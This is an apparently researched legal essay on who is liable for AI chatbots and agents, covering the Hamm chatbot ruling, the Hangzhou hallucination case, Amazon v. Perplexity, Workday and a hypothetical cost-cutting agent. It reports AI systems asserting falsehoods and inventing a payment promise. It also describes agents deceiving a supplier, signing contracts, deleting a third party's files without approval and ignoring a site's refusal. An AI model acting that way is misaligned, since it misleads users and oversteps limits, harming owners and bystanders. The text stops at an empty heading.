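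The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW demanded that Aesthetify promise not to repeat the claims. The company switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist doctor, and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. But it refused to sign the promise, and the association sued under the law against misleading commercial practices. The association has published the judgment.

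Aesthetify's defence had more substance than Air Canada's. The company said that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only texts from Aesthetify's own site, which contained no false titles. It also said that the system worked autonomously on probabilities, that nobody could tell why it had produced these replies, and that no human had decided on them.

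On 12 May 2026 the court rejected all of these arguments. It relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice that when software assembled contracts from a customer's answers, the company behind the software was the one acting. The Hamm judges acknowledged that people had written the building blocks of those contracts beforehand, which might not be true of a chatbot's sentences. They thought the difference unimportant because in both cases the company had decided to use software that then worked without anyone's help. The court took the quick repair as proof that Aesthetify had enough control. It also held the company responsible for the contractor it had hired.

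The repair is good evidence of control over a subject once somebody has identified the problem. It is weaker evidence of control beforehand, since a filter for one word does not stop a chatbot from inventing a price or an award. The court argued more convincingly that Aesthetify should have foreseen this particular question. People considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company itself advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff.

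Aesthetify also invoked the autocomplete ruling of 2013, under which Google had to act only once it learned of a violation. The court said that this rule did not apply in this area of law. Duties to prevent other people's violations did not apply either, because the chatbot was not another person and the violation was the company's own. Even if they had applied, Aesthetify would have breached them by failing to test such an obvious question before the launch.

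The judges also rejected the claim that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. They believed that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. They cited no study of consumer trust, but their point about the company's motives is hard to answer. The judge in Walters had reached the opposite conclusion about one experienced journalist, so both findings can be right.

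The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Because the questions in this case were neutral, the court did not decide whether a company would also be responsible for a false reply that a user had provoked with a slanted question.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In 2025 a Chinese user, Mr. Liang, asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot continued to present the information as correct. It then produced a statement that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed the model and ran the service.

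He must have lost in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons, gives that date and cites a notice of 29 December in which the court announced that the judgment had already taken legal effect. The lawyer Liang, of the firm Gowling WLG, instead dates the ruling to January 2026.

The court dealt with the promise and the false information separately. It held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding declaration, because Chinese law does not recognize it as a person. It also found that the promise was not the company's, because the chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the system to convey an intention to pay compensation, as a firm would if it set up software to conclude contracts on fixed terms. Given how such systems work, Mr.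 Liang could not reasonably have relied on the promise.

The court held that the company was liable for the false information only if it was at fault. China's strict liability for defective products did not apply because the court regarded the chatbot as a service. In the United States, by contrast, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* has let product claims over a chatbot go forward. The Chinese court required the company to review illegal and harmful content strictly, warn users clearly about errors and use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy, but not to guarantee that every answer was true. CTILS reports that the company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and had shown that it used several layers of safeguards. The court also stressed that Mr. Liang had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed.

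### What separates the three cases

| | Air Canada | Aesthetify | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot's task** | Answer customers' questions about the airline | Answer questions about the clinic and book appointments | Answer questions on almost anything |
| **Reliance** | Moffatt bought tickets because of the answer | Nobody had to show it; a misleading effect on consumers was enough | Not reasonable, in the court's view |
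| **Fault** | Required and found | Not required for the injunction | Required and not found |
| **Did it speak for the company?** | Yes | Yes | Not when it promised money |

The chatbot's task explains most of the difference. Air Canada knows its own fares and Aesthetify knows its directors' qualifications, so each could have checked the answers against its records, and customers had good reason to think it had. The Hangzhou developer had no special knowledge of university campuses. If Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger the wrong opening hours for a Toronto museum, Rivers's remark that the chatbot is part of the website would still apply, but it would be much harder to argue that the airline had a duty to get the hours right. If Mr. Liang had asked the Hangzhou company's chatbot how to cancel his subscription to its service, the court's reasons for refusing to treat the answer as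 the company's own would look weak.

A promise also differs from a wrong answer. Moffatt only had to show that the airline had carelessly given misleading information, not that it had meant to offer a late refund. Mr. Liang wanted the promise itself to bind the company. If Air Canada's chatbot had offered 100,000 dollars to any passenger who caught it in a mistake, a passenger who claimed the money would probably have lost in Canada too, because nobody could reasonably think that an airline makes such offers through its fare assistant. A 20 per cent discount would be a harder case, because airlines make offers like that every day.

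Even when courts agree on whose words a chatbot's answers are, the results can differ because only some claims require proof of fault. The association in Hamm wanted only an order against repetition, so it did not matter how careful Aesthetify had been. Moffatt wanted money and had to prove carelessness. If a patient had chosen Aesthetify because of the invented titles and then sued for compensation, the company's choice of contractor and its testing before the launch would have become central.

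The developer of a deployer's chatbot plays little part in these rulings. Rivers did not need to ask who built Air Canada's system, and the Hamm judges treated Aesthetify as responsible for Curia Consulting's work. This helps customers, who can sue the one company they dealt with. Whether the deployer can recover the loss from its supplier depends mainly on their contract, and a clinic that bought a cheap chatbot may find that the supplier excluded liability for wrong answers. An innkeeper whom a booking site's chatbot accuses of fraud is in a weaker position than Moffatt, because the site has no records about him to check and owes him no service. He would have to argue, as Walters did, that a careful company should have prevented the false statement, or, if he lived in Germany, ask for an injunction.

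## Agents that act on a user's instruction

Aesthetify's chatbot could book appointments, but the Hamm court only had to judge what it had said. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an AI system's actions. Shoppers told Perplexity's assistant to buy things on Amazon, and it clicked through the shop for them. Amazon, which had forbidden this, sued Perplexity. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because its users had. This was the first time a federal appeals court had applied the anti-hacking laws to an AI agent, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

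### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI start-up, offers a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer as Google Chrome does. It has an optional feature, the Assistant, that carries out tasks on websites. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a kettle. On the court's description, this happens:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon's servers send it.
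2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to type "kettle" in the search box or press a certain button.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction on the page in the user's browser.
5. The browser passes the click to Amazon, which sends the next page, and the cycle starts again.

Perplexity's servers never exchange messages with Amazon's. But the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", according to a passage of the opinion reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*. It needs a request from the user and instructions from Perplexity. Amazon based its case on those instructions, while Perplexity's defence relied on the route the Assistant's messages take.

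Browsers usually identify themselves to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have identified the Assistant to Amazon. Amazon said it would have used such a string to block the Assistant.

### Amazon's case and the Facebook precedent

Before Comet's launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use its shop. After the launch, Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. It sued in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument in the complaint that it does not matter that the trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported Perplexity's claims that users' Amazon passwords stayed on their own devices and that Amazon's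 real concern was to keep showing them advertisements.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and on a similar California law. Under the CFAA provision Amazon used, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information. The plaintiff must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

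Amazon argued that the steps the Assistant takes are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers choose each one, including those in password-protected areas such as the checkout. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill function, which types in a user's address or card number, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). The comparison is fair in that the user's browser sends everything in both cases. It is weak on decisions, because autofill enters an address that the user has already supplied, while the Assistant may have to decide which of 40 kettle listings to open.

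Amazon also had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social-network contacts in one place. In a 2008 promotion, users could click a button to have Power's software invite their friends through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power had violated the CFAA by continuing after the letter, even though its users had agreed. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has thrown him out, the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to come back in.

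On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied this precedent to Perplexity. She found the question close but saw "strong evidence" that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorization after the letter. Users' consent was not enough, because Perplexity also needed Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order just before it was due to take effect.

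### Why the Ninth Circuit thought the user had entered

Judge Milan Smith began the August opinion with the question of who accessed the computer, because a defendant without permission violates the CFAA only if it was the one that did so. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that *Power Ventures* dealt mainly with permission and assumed that Power had accessed the computers. The precedent therefore did not bind the court on who had accessed Amazon's computers.

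Under *Van Buren*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, accessing a computer means entering the system or a part of it. Perplexity had not done so directly, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. Amazon could still argue that Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. The court answered that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user had accessed Amazon with its help. In the court's view, receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entry.

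The remark about tools rules out the Assistant as the wrongdoer, but Amazon had not sued the Assistant. The remark does not settle whether the company or the shopper gained access, since either can use a tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the definition that the court cited covers companies as well as individuals. In the Air Canada case, tribunal member Rivers also refused to treat software as a legal person, and he concluded that the chatbot's answer was the airline's. The Ninth Circuit started from the same premise but leaned towards the user rather than the deployer. The user differed from Perplexity in that the user had started the task and the user's browser had sent all the requests.

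The court drew some support from *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a trial judge had found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it collected data that Meta had already sent to the user. The judges conceded that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, but they still relied on the fact that, as with the extension, the company's servers have no direct contact with the website's.

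The judges also found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon sought only an injunction, because the CFAA has the same meaning in civil suits and prosecutions. The judges worried that if Perplexity had violated the CFAA, its users might also have committed a crime by helping it. They doubted that Congress had meant to put ordinary shoppers at that risk.

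The Californian claim was harder to dismiss, because that statute also covers anyone who causes a computer "to be accessed", and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's instructions arguably do that. The court acknowledged that the definition was broader but said the focus was still on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because the court did not explain why only the user could count as causing access. A user who asks for a kettle causes the visit to Amazon, but Perplexity's servers cause the individual clicks.

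Amazon also lost on the other requirements for an injunction. It had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the court found this harm abstract and said that shoppers would blame the Assistant they had chosen. Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risks was limited.

### What the ruling left open

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass, for what the Assistant does. Because they ruled only on access, they also did not decide whether Perplexity had permission or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They acknowledged that a company with more control over its agent, or whose servers contact the website directly, might itself be the one that gains access. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still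 control access through its terms of service.

On 18 August Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court left its decision in place on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Because the ruling depends so much on how Comet works, Amazon could reopen the question of access if it proved that the court's description of Comet was wrong.

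Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had also started to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that access by an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use what people share with it but cannot see their passwords.

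Constantin observes that Amazon now relies on contract law in both disputes. A contract claim can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn, but a trial judge later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. But an agreement binds only those who have accepted it, and in the shopping disputes the people who have clearly accepted Amazon's conditions are its customers. To use those conditions against Perplexity or Meta, Amazon might have to argue that the company induced Amazon's customers to break them, which would presume that the customers did something wrong. Wilson Sonsini lists such a claim, called tortious interference, among those the court did not rule out.

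### The briefs and the commentators

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that an agent shopping on a user's instruction does nothing different from a person visiting the same site in a browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). Amazon called Perplexity's Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026).

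EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supported Perplexity, and the browser maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined it. Mozilla has a stake because a rule that attributes a browser's visits to its maker would make it answerable for everything its users open. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, took the same side. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, their brief urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws. Journalists and academics have more to lose from that reading than shoppers do, because they also send software to websites whose owners would prefer to refuse it.

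The full list of briefs in SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) also includes those from the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for news publishers, and from similar groups for retailers and airlines. Their members run websites and would benefit from a rule that lets site owners block agents. A news site that depends on advertising earns little when an assistant summarizes an article for a reader. An airline may prefer to deal with its passengers directly rather than through a booking service.

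Amazon's spokeswoman argued for refusal by comparison with food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That is a reasonable demand on a business that resells a restaurant's meals, but a restaurant would have trouble forbidding a customer to send a friend to collect dinner. Comet resembles the friend because it works for one customer at a time, in that customer's own account, but it also resembles the delivery app because one company decides how its software runs errands for all its users.

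McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, called Judge Chesney's decision "shockingly poor" and thought the appeals court had replaced it with a better precedent. He warned that Perplexity might still lose on other grounds. In comments below the post, Goldman was less sure how far the reasoning would reach. He recalled *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that brokers used to buy up scarce event tickets.

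Goldman writes that the facts of that case remain murky. As he understands them, RMG gave its software to the brokers, who ran it themselves, and relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. If only the person who runs the software acts, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers instead. Or perhaps RMG's defeat shows that Amazon can beat Perplexity on a different legal theory.

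The cases may fit together because RMG did more than supply a tool. It helped its customers get past Ticketmaster's defences, and it could be responsible for that help even if it did not buy the tickets itself. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does for its users, and to treat a provider as the actor once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He predicts inconsistent rulings and high legal costs. Changing the facts of the kettle purchase one at a time helps show where the line might be.

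### The browser moves to the company's servers

If the browser ran in Perplexity's data centre and the user watched it through a window on her own screen, a Perplexity computer would request the pages from Amazon. Her instruction and the kettle she received would be the same, but the main reason for the ruling would no longer apply, and *Power Ventures* would be hard to distinguish. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents are riskier for their makers if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay.

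It makes some sense for a statute about entering computers to distinguish between requests sent from the user's machine and those sent from the company's, and engineers can tell a judge which machine sent a request. The distinction has little to do with responsibility more broadly, because in both cases the user has asked for the same thing and the company has made the same decisions. The user may still be the actor when the company's machine sends the request. In *Cablevision*, the video recorder was on the company's premises, and the court still held that the customer had made the copy.

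Companies will notice that they face less legal risk when their agents connect to websites through the customer's computer. Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. This may protect privacy, since passwords can stay on the user's device. But a company might choose this design only because the website's complaint would then be against the user.

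### The instruction gets vaguer

A user could tell the Assistant to buy a particular red kettle on Amazon for no more than $40, to buy a decent kettle from Amazon, or to buy whatever a new flat needs from any shop it chooses. In each case her own browser sends the requests, so a court that looked only at the route the requests took would find that she accessed the shop's website.

The user's intention is harder to establish in the last case. The CFAA covers only intentional access, and Perplexity argued that the intention was the user's because the Assistant did everything at her direction. That argument is convincing when she names the shop. If she never thought of Amazon, the company's software selected the site, and she may not find out until the package arrives. A vaguer instruction also leaves more to Perplexity's servers, and the court expressly left open whether greater control by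 the company would change the answer.

The user is responsible for what the agent buys, as long as it falls within what she asked for, just like the father in Nickel's example who sends his daughter for flour. She can therefore be the buyer of the kettle even where it would be strange to say that she had entered Amazon's computers on purpose.

### The agent continues after a refusal

In the real case, Amazon refused Perplexity permission several times, but the court still treated the user as the one who gained access. The refusals were relevant to whether the access was permitted, which the court did not decide. A shopper might not have known about them, because they went to Perplexity.

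Suppose that during the task a notice appears in the browser saying that the shop does not accept AI agents. If the Assistant stops and shows the notice to the user, and she tells it to carry on, she has decided to ignore the refusal. If the Assistant closes the notice and continues without telling her, she has not made that decision, and only whoever trained or instructed the software to treat such notices as obstacles could have made it behave differently. The same is true of Perplexity's decision not to identify the Assistant to Amazon, which no user asked for or could have changed by wording a request more carefully.

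A website's letter of objection puts the company on notice, as a complaint does a bookseller. Before the letter arrives, the company can say that it only supplies a tool and does not know which websites object. Afterwards it knows, and it can switch the Assistant off on that website for every user, which no single user can do. This was the core of Judge Chesney's reasoning, and the Ninth Circuit did not reject it. A court hearing a tort claim could hold both that the user bought the kettle and that Perplexity is responsible for continuing to direct purchases on a site that had told it to stop.

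Such a rule would give website owners a lot of power, though. A shop could ban every assistant except its own with one letter. The Ninth Circuit thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice", and treating any refusal as binding would cause the same problem. A refusal based on security, or on a flood of automated requests, deserves more weight than one meant to keep customers looking at sponsored products.

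### The company profits from steering the purchase

Suppose a kettle maker pays the assistant's provider a commission on every sale, and the software favors that maker's kettles without telling the user. She asks for the best kettle under $40 and gets the one that pays the provider the highest commission. Her browser still sends every request. Under the Ninth Circuit's test she still accessed Amazon, and as far as the shop can tell, she is still the buyer.

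But she no longer really chose the kettle, and the provider did not choose it on her behalf. As with Nickel's navigation system and the coffee retailer, the provider followed the wishes of whoever paid it when choosing the kettle.

Under long-established law, a person who buys for someone else as their legal agent must act loyally for them and may not take a secret commission from the seller. Whether a company that offers an AI assistant owes its users the same duty is an open question. Calling the assistant a "tool" doesn't help users claim that duty, because nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Any such duty would fall on the company, so the assistant's lack of legal personality should not matter.

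The Ninth Circuit assumed that a dissatisfied shopper would hold the Assistant responsible because she had chosen to use it. That assumption is reasonable for bad choices she can recognize, such as a kettle that costs twice as much as the one beside it. She would hardly be able to notice a small, steady preference for one maker, but the provider could detect it by comparing thousands of purchases.

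### What the user can see

If the user is the actor, the user also bears the consequences. Amazon could close her account or sue her for breaking its conditions. Goldman asks whether it could also bring hacking claims against her. That seems unlikely for a customer who uses her own password to look at her own account, because *Van Buren* concerns whether someone enters areas that are off limits to them, and her account is open to her. The danger would be greater if she sent the Assistant in again after Amazon had closed the account or written to her personally. Liability in *Power Ventures* depended on that kind of persistence. The court invoked lenity so that users would not become criminals for helping Perplexity, but under its own reading the users are the ones who gain access.

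Despite that exposure, the user knows little about what the Assistant does. She can read her own request and watch the pages that appear in her browser, but she can't see the instructions that Perplexity's servers send back or the reasons for them. She is unlikely to know whether her browser has disclosed the agent to the website, or that lawyers have exchanged letters about it. She can read Amazon's conditions, but few people read a shop's terms before buying from it, and she would have to read new terms for every shop the Assistant visited.

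Goldman sees merit on both sides and expects no easy answer. Contractual barriers to ordinary browsing would expose people to lawsuits they could not have anticipated. But website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, and Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, so it is not obvious why a court should ignore them.

Part of the difficulty comes from looking for a single actor. The law firm Shumaker notes that many statutes depend on what a person "knows", "intends" or "causes", and a different party may meet each of those conditions in the same purchase. The user intends to buy a kettle, while the company knows that the shop objects and its servers cause the click. It would be fairer to hold the user responsible for what she asked for and any warning she chose to override, and the company for how its software carried out the request, including any concealment, evasion or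 hidden commissions. Courts can divide responsibility this way under tort law, which the Ninth Circuit left available, but doing so is much harder under a statute that they read as depending only on who gained access.

On this view, visible notice matters a great deal. A Muse user who read Amazon's notice and told the assistant to try again had a fair chance to stop, but a Comet user who asked for a kettle and received one may have had no reason to think anybody objected.

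## Agents that make choices nobody specified

A shopper who asks an AI assistant to buy a kettle knows roughly what will arrive, but other instructions leave far more for the AI to decide. Suppose the owner of a translation agency that spends $10,000 a month on software tells an AI agent to cut the bill by 20%, then leaves for a conference. When she returns, the bill is $8,000, and the agent has made ten decisions to reach that figure.

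| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Cut the software bill | The owner |
| Cut it by 20% | The owner |
| Give the agent the company's card, email account and administrator password | The owner |
| Ask for approval only when a single payment exceeds $5,000 | The company that sells the agent |
| Measure how much staff use a program by their logins over the past 90 days | The agent |
| Cancel a planning tool that nobody had opened, saving $600 a month | The agent |
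| Tell the supplier of the office software, falsely, that a rival had offered a lower price | The agent |
| Sign a three-year contract with that supplier, saving $700 a month | The agent |
| Take design-software licences away from eight employees, saving $400 a month | The agent |
| Close a storage account, saving $300 a month and deleting a freelance translator's files | The agent |

Of the ten decisions, the owner made three, the agent made six, and the seller made one, months earlier and for all its customers. The new contract never triggered a request for approval because the supplier bills by the month. The freelancer lost four months' work because she had kept her drafts in the agency's storage account, with its permission. She never dealt with the agent, and neither the owner nor the seller knew that her files were there.

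An agent's choice is not objectionable merely because the owner did not make it. She would have been glad to lose the planning tool, and an agent that asked about every step would have saved her little work. People have always delegated choices, and an employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee causes while doing the job, though the employee is liable too. When the delegate is software, there is no employee to hold liable, so the freelancer can bring a claim only against the agency, the seller or the developer of the model. Which of them is liable depends on the kind of claim.

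### The three-year contract

The supplier wants the agency to pay for three years. In the United States it can rely on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to one without a person reviewing it, so an ordinary online checkout qualifies. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and wrote in their comments that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and change their own instructions, and left the courts to decide how the definition applies to such programs.

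The rule is fair to the supplier, which saw an order from the agency's account and had no way to know how the owner had worded her request. Only she could have limited the agent. But treating the agent as a tool leaves her slightly worse off than if she had sent an employee. When an employee signs something beyond his instructions, the company can argue that it never gave the other side any reason to think he had the authority. The owner can't make that argument about a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed.

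The UN's trade law commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, but it binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Under the Model Law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system to perform it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. However, the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that.

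A recent incident shows how little that exception might help. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had little reason to expect the agent to agree to a sponsorship. But companies do sponsor conferences, and a businessman who thought he was writing to Heyneman would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. Unless the messages contained some clue, the exception would not have applied. It would apply more often if agents had to identify themselves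 as AI, because the other side would then have a reason to ask whether a person had approved the deal.

Yao thinks a request for meetings should not authorize a five-figure commitment, and that the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could agree to payments with no spending cap and without asking for confirmation. This is compatible with holding the user to the contract. The businessman could collect from Heyneman, who could then try to recover the money from the company that sold him the agent, if its terms of service allow that.

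### What the programmer knew

Contract law sometimes releases a party that made a serious mistake if the other side knew about it. When two programs trade, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a trading firm, traded using its own software. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its system off from outside market prices, and most orders disappeared from the exchange. B2C2's program, unable to find enough prices, used a price its programmer had set for such cases, 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. Quoine's system then automatically closed the positions of customers who had traded on credit by buying B2C2's ether at roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades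 the next day, and B2C2 sued.

No person knew of the trades as they happened. The majority reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the contracts formed. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and had meant to profit from that mistake. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when the market was thin, so B2C2 won on the contract claim. Lord Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

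The majority's test suits a program whose prices a person set. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares traditional software to a vending machine, which does what its maker specified for each coin and button, and contrasts it with a spam filter that works out its own rules from examples. Suppose the supplier's system had mistakenly offered the translation agency $70 licences for 70 cents, and the agency's agent had ordered 500. No programmer would have considered that price or that supplier. If courts looked only at what a programmer knew, the agency would keep the bargain every time, even if the agent had recorded that the price was probably an error.

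The trial judge in *Quoine* left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. Under Lord Mance's approach, a court need not answer that question, because the outcome depends on what a sensible buyer would have noticed. The Model Law's exception is similar and would release the supplier here, since nobody expects to sell a $70 licence for 70 cents and any buyer should know that.

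### Decisions about people

The agent also took licences away from eight employees because they had logged in least. Some of them may have been on sick or parental leave, and the agent's rule could disadvantage them although nobody intended this. American discrimination law already covers some choices of this kind. In a disparate-impact claim, a worker argues that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group much more than others, and need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The dispute is then mostly about which company made the decision.

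Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour. He sued Workday, not the employers. Workday answered that it only sold software, so the discrimination laws did not apply to it.

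In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the main claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). The statutes Mobley sued under define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and she held that he had plausibly alleged that Workday was one. According to the complaint, employers had handed Workday a function that was traditionally theirs, "rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, 2024), and its tools took part in deciding who advanced, beyond applying criteria that employers had set. The judge rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and found that he had not plausibly alleged that it intended its tools to discriminate.

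The legal agent in this ruling is the company Workday, not its software. The law firm Akin observes that the ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. A system's autonomy is usually a reason against finding legal agency, but in *Mobley* it supported that finding, because the more the software decides, the more of the employer's job the employer has given to Workday. The ruling does not release the employers, who, as Lin wrote, cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to somebody else, so Workday and an employer can both be liable for the same rejection.

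In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the central question was whether Workday's system disadvantaged older applicants. She thought the parties could argue that with common evidence, however much weight each employer gave to the system's recommendations. Workday then argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that view but that Lin did not. On 22 June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed nationwide because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there, according to Miller (2026), *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*. On 6 July she refused to let Workday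 appeal the age ruling to the Ninth Circuit immediately, according to Law360's list of rulings in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. The evidence may be hard to get, because the judge ruled on 1 June that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. A company can therefore test its system for bias and keep the results from the people affected, at least if it runs the tests through its lawyers.

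The seller of the translation agency's agent is further from the employer's role than Workday is, because handing out software licences is not hiring and no employer specifically gave the seller that job. If the owner had asked for a 20% cut in the wage bill and the agent had picked eight people to dismiss, the case would be much closer to *Mobley*.

### The defence that California abolished

The freelancer has no contract with the seller and no discrimination claim, so she has to sue in tort. Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

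The rule applies to the agency, the seller and the developer of the underlying model. But, as Yao points out, it does not determine how a court should divide the loss among them. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable and blame somebody else. The freelancer must still prove that at least one of them was careless. The owner handed over an administrator password without checking whose files the account contained. The seller's agent asked for approval based on the size of a payment, and closing an account costs nothing, so the agent could delete data permanently without asking. The seller's mistake is easier to criticize, because the seller had months to consider which actions can't be undone and made the same choice for every customer.

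It is uncertain how much the rule changes in practice. Air Canada tried a defence like the forbidden one over its chatbot before the rule existed, and lost. A defendant can also reintroduce much of the same evidence by arguing that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable because the agent chose it. A judge then has to separate the argument about autonomy, which the rule forbids, from the argument about foreseeability, which it allows. The rule's practical effect may be to make defendants discuss their own conduct, such as what they tested and which limits they set, instead of the nature of the machine.

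### Four scholarly positions

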